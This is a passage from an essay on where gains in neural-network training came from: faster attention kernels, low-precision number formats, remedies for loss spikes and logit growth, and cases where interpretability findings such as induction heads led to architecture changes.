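The gains described so far came from changing what a network computes, what it learns from, or how training adjusts its weights. Developers can also run the same calculation faster on the same chips, or round its numbers more coarsely so that it takes less time and memory. Either method lets them train a larger model or train for longer on the same budget.

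### Memory traffic

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, and moving them there often takes longer than the arithmetic. NVIDIA's A100, a common training chip in the early 2020s, can do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its main memory delivers at most 2 trillion bytes per second. If a program does fewer than 150 operations per byte it moves, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

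Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 1,400 operations per byte of data moved, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. Softmax takes only a few operations per number, so it is limited by how fast memory can supply the data. The A100 also has a much faster memory beside its arithmetic units, but this holds only about 20 megabytes in total, compared with 40 to 80 gigabytes in the main memory.

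### FlashAttention

Attention multiplies every query by every key, so a text of N tokens produces an N × N table of logits. The standard program writes this table to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes out the resulting proportions, and reads those back to mix the values. For 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes at two bytes each. A layer with 16 attention heads produces 16 such tables, which take up 2.1 gigabytes for a single text.

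Other researchers had tried to approximate attention with less arithmetic, but many of their methods ran no faster because they did not account for memory traffic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computed exact attention without storing the full table. Its kernel (a program that carries out one operation on the chip) uses tiling: it loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, finishes its work on them there and moves on to the next block. The softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a sum over a whole row of the table, when the kernel has seen only part of that row.

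A running softmax solves this. For each query, the kernel keeps the largest logit so far, m, a running sum ℓ and a running output o. When a block with logits s and values v arrives, it computes

m′ = max(m, largest s in the block)

ℓ ← e^(m−m′)·ℓ + Σ e^(s−m′)

o ← e^(m−m′)·o + Σ e^(s−m′)·v

and then replaces m with m′. After the last block, the answer is o/ℓ. (The 2022 version divides after every block, which gives the same result.)

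Suppose the first block has logits 1 and 2 with values 10 and 20. Then m = 2, ℓ = 1.368 and o = 23.68. The second block has one logit, 4, with the value 30, so m rises to 4. The kernel multiplies the old ℓ and o by e^(2−4) = 0.135 and adds the new terms, which gives ℓ = 1.185 and o = 33.20. Dividing o by ℓ gives 28.02, exactly what softmax gives for all three logits at once.

Training needs the proportions a second time to work out the gradients. FlashAttention recalculates them block by block from m and ℓ instead of storing them. For 8,192 tokens, those two numbers per query take up 66 kilobytes per head, about 2,000 times less than the table. The recalculation adds arithmetic but still saves time, as Dao's team measured on an A100 for the attention of a medium-sized GPT-2:

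| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Dao and colleagues proved that their algorithm, FlashAttention, returns the same output as standard attention for any queries, keys and values, apart from small rounding differences caused by adding numbers in a different order. It therefore works equally well for a trained network, an untrained one or random numbers, and knowing what the weights had learned could not have helped anyone invent it. The smallest GPT-2 reached the same perplexity, 18.2, after 2.7 days of training with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's optimized code and 9.5 days with a widely used version from Hugging Face. As with new optimizers, the largest speed-up was measured against the weakest baseline. Against the record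 time for training BERT, an earlier language model, the gain was 15%.

Developers have had to rework FlashAttention for each new generation of chips. Version 3, for NVIDIA's Hopper chips, runs the softmax and the matrix multiplications at the same time. According to *Sim-FA* (2026), version 3's developers chose the block sizes by profiling, or timing the alternatives. Version 4, from 2026, is for the newer Blackwell chips, on which matrix multiplication has sped up more than the operations around it.

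*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes the resulting bottleneck. A block of 256 queries and 128 keys needs 32,768 exponentials. Each processor on a B200 Blackwell chip can compute 16 per clock cycle, so the block's exponentials take 2,048 cycles, the same time as its matrix multiplications. Version 4 of FlashAttention therefore calculates 10 to 25% of the exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions on other units.

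Stashuk's team made attention another 7.3% faster on average, although one of the four kinds of calculation they tested became 1.5% slower. In some cases, their kernel replaces the running maximum with a fixed number, which is safe only while the logits stay within a certain range. In others, it holds the maximum constant after the first block, checks for problems and recalculates where necessary. The kernel therefore depends slightly on the size of a network's logits, but not on their meaning.

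### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. Formats with fewer bits have a smaller range, coarser steps or both:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
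| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

Using half as many bits per number halves the memory traffic, and newer chips also do arithmetic faster at lower precision. On NVIDIA's GB200, matrix multiplication runs twice as fast in 8 bits as in BF16, and four times as fast in 4 bits, according to NVIDIA's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

Rounding can turn very small gradients into zero, as happens to a gradient of 10⁻⁸ in FP16. In 2017, researchers at Baidu and NVIDIA found a remedy called loss scaling. They multiplied the loss by a constant, which by the chain rule multiplies every gradient too, then divided the gradients by the same constant before updating the weights. With a constant of 1,024, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent. BF16 has the range of FP32, so it rarely needs loss scaling.

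Outliers cause the other kind of damage. Developers fit numbers into a narrow format by dividing them all by a common scale. FP4, for example, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. If 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 60 share a scale, it must be 10 to bring 60 down to 6, and the other three numbers round to zero. Block scaling limits this damage by giving each block of numbers its own scale. If the 60 is in another block, the other three can use a scale of 1/12. They become 3.6, −2.4 and 6, round to 4, −2 and 6, and convert back to 0.33, −0.17 and 0.5. With smaller blocks, an outlier affects fewer neighbours.

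### Training in 8 bits

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in 8-bit precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using one scaling factor for every 128 activations of a token and one for every block of 128 × 128 weights. DeepSeek kept embeddings, normalization, attention and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision.

DeepSeek also had to work around a weakness of its H800 chips, which kept only about 14 bits while adding up 8-bit products. In sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernels moved the partial sums into 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the need for such custom kernels confirms that earlier 8-bit methods were not good enough to save money. It also calls for rigorous checks that new methods work beyond the models and settings they were tuned on.

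DeepSeek tested its method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16, a difference about as large as the random variation between runs. The 16-billion-parameter model's training diverged when the team tried to simplify the method by giving the gradients of the activations the same square blocks as the weights. The researchers suspected that some tokens have far larger gradients than others, so a block covering many tokens contains gradients of very different sizes.

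### Training in 4 bits

NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. On programming tasks, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and a little over 1.5% higher at the end.

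NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scale. An older format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. If the largest number in a block is slightly above 3, MXFP4 rounds the scale up and leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

The format alone was not enough, and NVIDIA's recipe adds several protections:

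- About 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in BF16.
- Gradients use stochastic rounding. The number 2.4 becomes 2 with a probability of 60% and 3 with a probability of 40%, so the average is right, whereas ordinary rounding always gives 2.
- A Hadamard transform spreads outliers over their neighbours. It turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, and applying a matching transform to the other matrix in the multiplication cancels its effect on the result.
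- Weights share scales in blocks of 16 × 16, so that each weight rounds to the same value in the forward calculation and in the gradient calculation.

Removing any of these increased the 12-billion-parameter model's loss. In a model a tenth that size, several of the detailed choices, such as the size of the Hadamard transform, made no visible difference.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, improved on this recipe by replacing the square blocks with ordinary ones and using a less noisy way of rounding gradients without bias. After a trillion tokens, the loss was within 1.2% of BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with the 2025 recipe. Some layers still had to stay in BF16, because training the smaller model with every layer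 in 4 bits broke down after 300 billion tokens.

Agrusa's team also found that weaker recipes often looked better at first and that the ranking didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens. Short tests can show that a recipe fails outright but not which recipe is best, so finding the best one by trial and error requires long training runs.

MXFP4's loss was about one percentage point further from BF16's than NVFP4's was, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close that difference. At that rate, closing a 1.5% gap would take roughly 50% more tokens, which would offset part of the fourfold increase in arithmetic speed. NVIDIA also kept attention in higher precision in its runs, although *FLAMIA* (2026) now offers 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training.

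### Measuring the numbers before rounding them

Developers of low-precision training had good reason to look at the values inside a network. The researchers who introduced loss scaling had plotted the gradients of a trained image model and seen that many were too small for FP16, while much of the format's upper range went unused. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and others reported that in language models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few activation dimensions have values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Developers use small blocks and Hadamard transforms because of outliers like these. *MpFA* (2026), which describes low-precision attention kernels, uses NVFP4 instead of MXFP4 because blocks of 16 fit attention activations better.

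In each case, developers needed to know the size and distribution of the numbers, but not what the outlying dimensions represented. Sometimes they relied more on experiments than on these measurements. NVIDIA found that the last layers had larger rounding errors in their gradients, but chose which layers to keep in higher precision mainly by training models with different layers in BF16 and seeing which runs diverged.

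### Is there a ceiling?

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such optimizations can't add up to an exponential trend, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time and a number can't be stored in less than 1 bit. He guesses that developers might gain a factor of 20 over a slapdash first version on fixed hardware, and perhaps 3 over a version that already has the easy improvements. A generous upper limit is a factor of 40, since going from 40% to 100% utilization gives 2.5, and going from 16 bits to 1 would give 16 if every halving doubled the speed.

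Published utilization figures support him. A commenter on his essay lists 30% for a 2019 run on one chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Stashuk and colleagues measured that one of their kernels kept the matrix units busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all idle time would make it only 3.7% faster.

Byrnes also warns against counting these gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, buys more of them, drops to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data, and then gets back to 60%. It could report a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but anyone who has already counted the additional chips at 60% has included that improvement. The same double counting can happen when a new chip supports 4-bit arithmetic and engineers make 4-bit training work on it.

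Another commenter replies that every hardware change requires redoing some of the optimization, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. For example, the bottleneck that FlashAttention version 4 and its successor work around has already shifted, because the B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200. Influence also runs from software to hardware. DeepSeek asked chip makers to support small scaling blocks directly, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) recounts.

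Faster code can also change what developers can train. With FlashAttention, a small GPT-2 that read 4,096 tokens at a time trained in 3.6 days, while NVIDIA's code took 4.7 days to train one that read 1,024. The FlashAttention model's perplexity was 0.7 lower. A model using FlashAttention was also the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 tokens.

Byrnes is probably right that the gains on any one chip run out quickly and that much of this work should be counted as growth in compute. Both points affect how much the work adds to estimates of algorithmic progress, but developers still had to find these gains, and new chips would have delivered much less without them.

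### Where these gains came from

Dao's team derived FlashAttention theoretically, from the chip's memory limits and the algebra of softmax. Later versions combine the same kind of reasoning with trial and error, scored by running time. AI systems have begun to write such kernels too.

The gains from low-precision training came from theory, trial and error, and training statistics, and none came from mechanistic insight. The number formats and block scaling follow partly from hardware limits. Stochastic rounding and the Hadamard transform come from mathematics, while the choice of which layers to keep at higher precision came from trial and error. Loss scaling and the treatment of outliers depended on the measured sizes of gradients and activations, which makes them the clearest contribution from training statistics so far.

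## What did monitoring activations and logits contribute?

Developers measured the numbers inside networks to decide how to round them. Similar measurements helped them deal with the breakdowns that sometimes occur partway through large training runs. The loss may jump suddenly and usually recover (a loss spike), or rise and not come back down by itself (a divergence).

When a small experiment diverges, the developer loses an hour and tries other settings, but a run that lasts for months costs too much to repeat and has many more steps in which something can go wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, documents instability in long runs in unusual detail. The largest of these models has 375 billion parameters and trained for 450,000 steps. Its developers counted a spike whenever the loss exceeded the recent median by more than five times the usual fluctuation. In one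 spike, the loss was 1.07 instead of about 0.89, a difference of 15 times the usual fluctuation. In another, it jumped from about 0.9 to about 18.

The developers usually responded by resuming from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. In 40 cases they went back further. The longest rollback undid 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, nearly half the number used to train GPT-3.

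### Restarts without a diagnosis

Google's 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, had roughly 20 spikes in its loss during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), PaLM's developers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. They could do this without knowing what had gone wrong.

The data alone may not cause a spike. When the *K2-Horizon* team resumed its largest run from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or a few steps later. When the team resumed from step 196,000 instead, the run passed the same point without trouble. New spikes soon followed, and the team resumed from one later checkpoint more than forty times before going back to an earlier one got the run past them.

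*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a rougher run at Meta, with 175 billion parameters. The team's logbook has 114 pages, according to the forum post *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. When the loss diverged, the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They also lowered the threshold for gradient clipping to 0.3. When the gradient's norm, or overall size, exceeds the threshold, clipping scales the whole gradient down to that threshold. They tried replacing the AdamW optimizer with SGD, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

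Even this team used some training statistics to choose restart points. They noticed that when training diverged, the last layer's activations surged and the loss-scaling factor collapsed, so they restarted from points where that factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank.

Developers have since automated such responses. The training program in *OPEN-1B* (2026) skips five steps whenever the gradient norm exceeds 5. Only two batches in the whole run triggered this. The *K2-Horizon* team's program checks the loss every half hour and restarts the run if the loss has stayed too high for ten steps. The team also tested whether the gradient norm could warn of spikes in advance, but it rose clearly only in the last ten steps before a spike, and that rise may already be part of the spike. Developers needed more specific measurements to prevent failures rather than recover from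 them.

### Attention logits that grow too large

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues at Google describe building an image model over five times larger than any earlier one of its kind. Models with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand steps. The team traced this to extremely large attention logits, which made each position put nearly all its attention on a single other position.

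Softmax makes this hard to undo. If two keys have logits that differ by 2, the weaker one gets a share of 0.12. If they differ by 20, its share is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With two keys, the gradient that reaches the logits through a share p is proportional to

p · (1 − p)

which is 0.1 in the first case and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the second, about 50 million times smaller. Even if the network ought to attend to the weaker key, training can hardly move it in that direction.

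Dehghani's team applied layer normalization (LN) to the queries and keys before multiplying them:

attention shares = softmax( LN(q) · LN(k) / √d )

Query-key normalization came from then-unpublished work by Justin Gilmer, a member of the team, and others. It gives each query and key a length of √d, where d is the number of entries in each. The dot product of a query and a key is then at most d, and the logit, which is that product divided by √d, is at most √d. In the 22-billion-parameter model, d is 128, so the limit is about 11, however large the weights become. With normalization, the 8-billion-parameter model no longer diverged.

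*QUEST* (2026) reports the same failure in a much smaller image model, whose largest logits climbed rapidly before training crashed at around step 20,000.

The limit of √d holds only if nothing rescales the queries and keys after normalization, but normalization layers usually include learned multipliers called gains. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for predicting entries in tables, reports that these gains kept growing in one layer after the developers added query-key normalization. The training loss hardly changed, and the gradient norm rose only later. The developers noticed the problem because they were recording the gains directly. The released model uses query-key normalization without gains.

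### Output logits that drift

A second failure is that the logits for possible next tokens can all drift downwards together. Softmax divides by the sum Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as −98, −99 and −100. The ordinary loss depends only on these probabilities, so it does not prevent the drift. Very negative logits can be a problem in low precision, because BF16 values near −100 are 0.5 apart and rounding removes smaller differences between tokens.

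PaLM's developers added a penalty called the z-loss, which keeps ln Z near zero:

L = −ln p + 10⁻⁴ · (ln Z)²

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, ln Z is 2.4 and the z-loss penalty is 0.0006. For logits of −98, −99 and −100, ln Z is −97.6 and the penalty is 0.95, a large addition to a typical loss of 2 or 3. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the z-loss has become common in recipes for training language models.

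### Reproducing the failures in small models

Few researchers can afford to study a failure that appears only in very large models. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) caused two such failures, growing attention logits and drifting output logits, in small models by raising the learning rate. Output logits drifted even in a model with 2.4 million parameters. The remedies developed for large models also worked in small ones. With query-key normalization and the z-loss, the team could train models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without query-key normalization, the highest workable learning rate fell as models grew, and using μP did not make the normalization unnecessary.

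The team also predicted a training failure. At each learning rate, they plotted the largest attention logit early in training against model size and fitted a curve. Every run in which this logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 indicated that it would exceed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

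To test whether large logits were a cause or just a symptom, Wortsman's team set the logits to chosen sizes in a network with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse when the logits were around 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward blocks.

The same kind of plot exposed a problem that few people had documented. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, until they were about as small as ε, the constant in AdamW that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁸ and ε is also 10⁻⁸, AdamW's step is

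10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) = ½

of its intended size. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a very high learning rate. These experiments concern slow divergence, however, and Wortsman and colleagues did not try to reproduce the sudden spikes that interrupted PaLM.

### QK-Clip

Moonshot AI found attention-logit growth more often with Muon than with AdamW. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that in a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logits soon passed 1,000. The company could not use query-key normalization, because its form of attention saves memory by never writing out the full keys when the finished model runs. It created QK-Clip instead. After each training step, the program looks up the largest logit S in each attention head. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it shrinks that head's query and key weights:

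W_q ← √(τ/S) · W_q

W_k ← √(τ/S) · W_k

Moonshot set the clipping threshold, τ, to 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, clipping halves the head's query and key weights, which lowers the logit to 100. Moonshot treats one part of the keys differently because all heads share it. Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once, and after that none did.

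Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so the clean run does not prove that clipping prevented spikes. Its controlled test, on a 3-billion-parameter model, showed only that clipping at 30 did not noticeably affect the loss. *DriveZero* (2026) adds a direct comparison for a driving system's image model, where training had spikes without QK-Clip and none with QK-Clip at a threshold of 1,000.

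QK-Clip does not prevent every failure. In *Musec* (2026), small language models trained with Muon at a very high learning rate diverged with or without QK-Clip, while a method that limits the singular values of the momentum kept training stable. Large logits are also not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used model. The large values came mostly from heads that act as attention sinks. The maximum changed by less than 1% during fine-tuning, and the run did not need QK-Clip.

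Where developers intervene also matters. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) compared remedies for low-precision runs that were about to fail, applying each at the same step. Clipping based on the queries and keys rescued both test runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. One adjustment inside the softmax rescued neither, with final losses of 6.45 and 8.07. The researchers could tell from the measurement when to act, but they had to find out by experiment which remedy would work.

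### Do researchers know what causes spikes?

Researchers have proposed several possible causes of loss spikes. One is curvature, since steps overshoot when the loss curves too sharply for the learning rate. Another is a delay in Adam's running average of squared gradients. *COPUS* describes a case where the developers increased the batch size and the learning rate together while the average still reflected the earlier gradients, so the steps were briefly too large. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* cites research that attributes spikes to rounding errors in attention kernels, and notes that a remedy can work without identifying the mechanism behind a spike. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem.

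The timing of spikes also varies. *K2-V2* (2025), about an earlier model from the *K2-Horizon* developers, reports that most occurred in the first 40% of training. In six of the seven later runs or phases, only 43 to 67% occurred that early. The developers suspect this is because they kept the learning rate at its peak in those runs instead of lowering it gradually.

### Does this count as understanding trained weights?

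Monitoring activations and logits arguably contributed some understanding of the trained model. Besides seeing a value rise, researchers identified the component that failed, sometimes down to the individual heads, and explained why training could not repair the damage.

But the explanation concerns the size of the logits, not what the heads had learned. The same remedies worked for photographs, text, tables and driving scenes, so they probably didn't depend on what a particular network had learned. Logit measurements therefore belong with training statistics.

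An AI agent could log the same numbers. The program already calculates the attention logits, and QK-Clip needs only the largest one from each head. Choosing what to log takes more judgement, but the list of obvious candidates is short, and an agent could record them all. Pure trial and error on small models might well have missed query-key normalization, since small models often train well without it at ordinary learning rates. An agent could avoid this problem by using the approach from Wortsman's experiments, raising the learning rate until a small model fails and then testing remedies.

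Knowing what the heads do could still help in some cases, because researchers cannot tell Qwen's harmless heads from those that ruin a run by the largest logit alone. Moonshot clipped every head above the threshold without making that distinction and found no loss of quality in its tests.

### How much capability does stability buy?

These methods mostly let developers train larger models or use higher learning rates, so their value depends on how much the extra scale helps. Dehghani's team compared its 22-billion-parameter model with an earlier 4-billion-parameter one by training a simple classifier on the output of each. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 89.5% on ImageNet and from 71.5% to 74.3% on ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs. Query-key normalization doesn't account for all of this gain, because the team might have finished training a large model another way, such as with a lower learning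 rate.

Developers have often completed training without a cure for instability. Meta's team used restarts and manual changes to finish its 175-billion-parameter model, which roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 14 tasks. The *K2-Horizon* rollbacks discarded at most about 164,000 steps, the total if each had been as deep as the deepest in its phase of training, while 450,000 steps led to the final model. Preventing every rollback would therefore have had a compute-equivalent gain below 1.4, not counting routine restarts, and probably far below it.

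The gain from stabilizing training is much larger when restarting can't save a run, because a model that permanently diverges is useless regardless of how much compute was used. Stability is therefore an extreme case of a gain that depends on scale. The small-scale experiment that compared six years of recipes and datasets included query-key normalization and the z-loss in its 2025 recipe, but they probably had little effect there. Estimates based on small models will therefore tend to understate what these methods contribute, though crediting them with everything a large model can do will overstate it.

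### Where these gains came from

None of the gains described here came from mechanistic insight. Developers found rollbacks, skipped batches, lower learning rates and tighter clipping by trial and error, though Meta used training statistics to help choose restart points. Training statistics led developers to query-key normalization for large models, QK-Clip and the smaller ε, which they then confirmed by experiment. The z-loss also came from watching logits, though the algebra of softmax shows why the ordinary loss lets them drift. Wortsman's method of provoking failures in small models combines training statistics with trial and error.

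## Has insight into what a trained network computes ever led to a better one?

Researchers have also reported improvements that began with working out what particular filters, heads or tokens were doing in a trained network. This required a closer look at the network than query-key normalization or QK-Clip did. How much these cases count depends on how much the change helped and whether trial and error would have found it anyway.

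### AlexNet's first filters

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin and started the boom in deep learning. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that nobody knew why such networks worked, so developers could improve them only by trial and error.

AlexNet's first layer slides small filters across a photograph. Each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. The filters' weights can be viewed directly as small images. To see what deeper layers responded to, Zeiler and Fergus picked one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and reversed the network's steps until they got back to pixels. Some steps keep only the largest value in each small area, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded where that value had been and put it back there when they reversed the step.

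Zeiler and Fergus found two faults in the network. The first layer's filters picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and the second layer contained false patterns caused by the large stride, the 4-pixel step between the points where a filter is applied. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels look like stripes that repeat every 20 when sampled every 4 pixels. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The share of validation images for which the right label was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

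This is mechanistic insight, since the researchers saw what the weights computed and inferred which settings were wrong. But developers often tune filter size and stride by trial and error. A training run took about 12 days on one graphics card, so testing every combination of three sizes and three strides would have taken about 108 card-days, a lot for a university group in 2013 but trivial today. Someone who knew signal processing might also have predicted the false patterns from the stride alone. The new first layer also does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the old one, which may account for part of the gain.

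Zeiler and Fergus also tried changing layer sizes without any such diagnosis. The best of these changes, enlarging three middle layers, lowered the error from 16.5% to 16.0%. The change guided by insight helped about three times as much, and it was still in use in 2015, when Kaiming He's residual networks also began with 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly one character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the LSTM's activations, with a penalty that pushed it to rely on few units. The classifier's weights revealed a single unit that tracked sentiment. Using that unit alone, they classified 92.30% of a set of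 film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. The network wrote mostly favourable reviews when they held the unit at a positive value and mostly unfavourable ones when they held it at a negative value.

People sometimes credit this discovery with leading OpenAI to its GPT models, because it suggested that a network can learn about meaning just by predicting text. Some influence is plausible, since Radford and Sutskever co-wrote the first GPT paper in 2018, but it is much less clear that finding the unit mattered. A classifier using the LSTM's activations scored 91.8% on another set of film reviews, beating the previous record of 90.2%, and that result alone would have shown that the approach worked. Pretraining a network on text and then adapting it to a task was not a new idea either, and Radford and colleagues credit it to a 2015 paper by Dai and Le.

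The team also found the sentiment neuron only after training and didn't change the training recipe because of it. They had chosen the type of LSTM by comparing smaller candidates. The neuron is a striking interpretability finding, but it isn't a documented capability gain from interpretability.

### Induction heads

Language models predict a token better when they have more of the preceding text to draw on, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced much of this ability in small transformers to pairs of attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token:

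1. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the second head looks for positions that follow an earlier "cat". It finds "sat" and attends to it.
3. The second head raises the logit for "sat", so the model is more likely to write "sat" next.

The second head, the induction head, works with any tokens, including random ones, because it does not rely on having seen the phrase in training. A one-layer transformer can't have induction heads of this kind, because the second head needs the first one's output.

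Olsson's team, at Anthropic, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They mixed each position's key k with the key of the position before it:

k̃ₜ = a·kₜ + (1 − a)·kₜ₋₁

where a is learned. The key for "sat" then contains some information about "cat" without any help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning that normally requires two layers. The team wanted to test an explanation rather than build a better model, but this is still a good example of mechanistic insight. They knew what the heads computed, and from this they worked out a change that would give a smaller network the same ability.

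Olsson and colleagues showed by removing heads that induction heads cause most in-context learning in small models without feed-forward blocks, but their evidence for large models was weaker and mainly correlational. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues later found that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form these heads grows with the square of the text's length.

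### H3, an architecture built for recall

The cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model avoids this by carrying a summary x of fixed size from one token u to the next:

xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + B·uₜ

yₜ = C·xₜ + D·uₜ

State space models needed little compute on long texts but were worse than transformers at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two artificial tasks. They chose them because Olsson's team had linked such tasks to in-context learning. In one, the model must give the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, called associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". Transformers solved both tasks, and existing state space models did not.

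Fu's team designed a layer, H3, to supply what was missing. It computes three signals, Q, K and V, for each token and combines them as

Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. The shift model delays K, so that when the layer reads "2", the delayed signal still holds "a". Multiplying this by V links the two, and the diagonal model keeps the result in memory. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q releases the "2". The shift does the same job as the first head in an induction pair.

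The table gives accuracy on the two tasks and perplexity on web text. The language models had about 125 million parameters.

| Model | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
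| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 almost closed the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 points of perplexity. But an older state space model with two attention layers beat it by 0.8, so most of that gain did not depend on H3's design. Results on the recall tasks also did not always predict perplexity. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but had a lower perplexity.

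The team used mechanistic insight to choose which tests to run. The work on induction heads gave a reason to think recall mattered for language, though associative recall was an older task and anyone could have found that state space models fail at recall by comparing scores. The multiplications in H3 came from an earlier method, linear attention. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, H3 was the first to close most of the gap. The survey also notes that H3's layer still treats every token by the same fixed rule. Later designs such as Mamba removed this limitation. H3 was a step in a line of research and did not become a lasting part of language models.

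### Attention sinks

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted language models to handle very long conversations without storing the keys and values of every token. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, a Meta model, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens as well as the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

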